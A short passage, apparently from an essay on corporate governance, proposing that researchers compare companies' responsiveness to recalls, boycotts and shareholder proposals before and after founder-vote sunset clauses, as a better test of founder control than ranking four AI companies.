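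Companies in other industries could supply many more cases. Some have sunset clauses that end a founder's extra votes on a date fixed years in advance, so the timing is not a reaction to a current dispute. Researchers could compare how each company handled product recalls, boycotts and shareholder proposals in the years before and after that date, counting the days from complaint to correction instead of relying on ratings. Founders who accept a sunset clause may be unusually open to outside opinion, so the results might not apply to someone like Musk. This comparison would still come closer to isolating the effect of founder control than any ranking of four AI companies.
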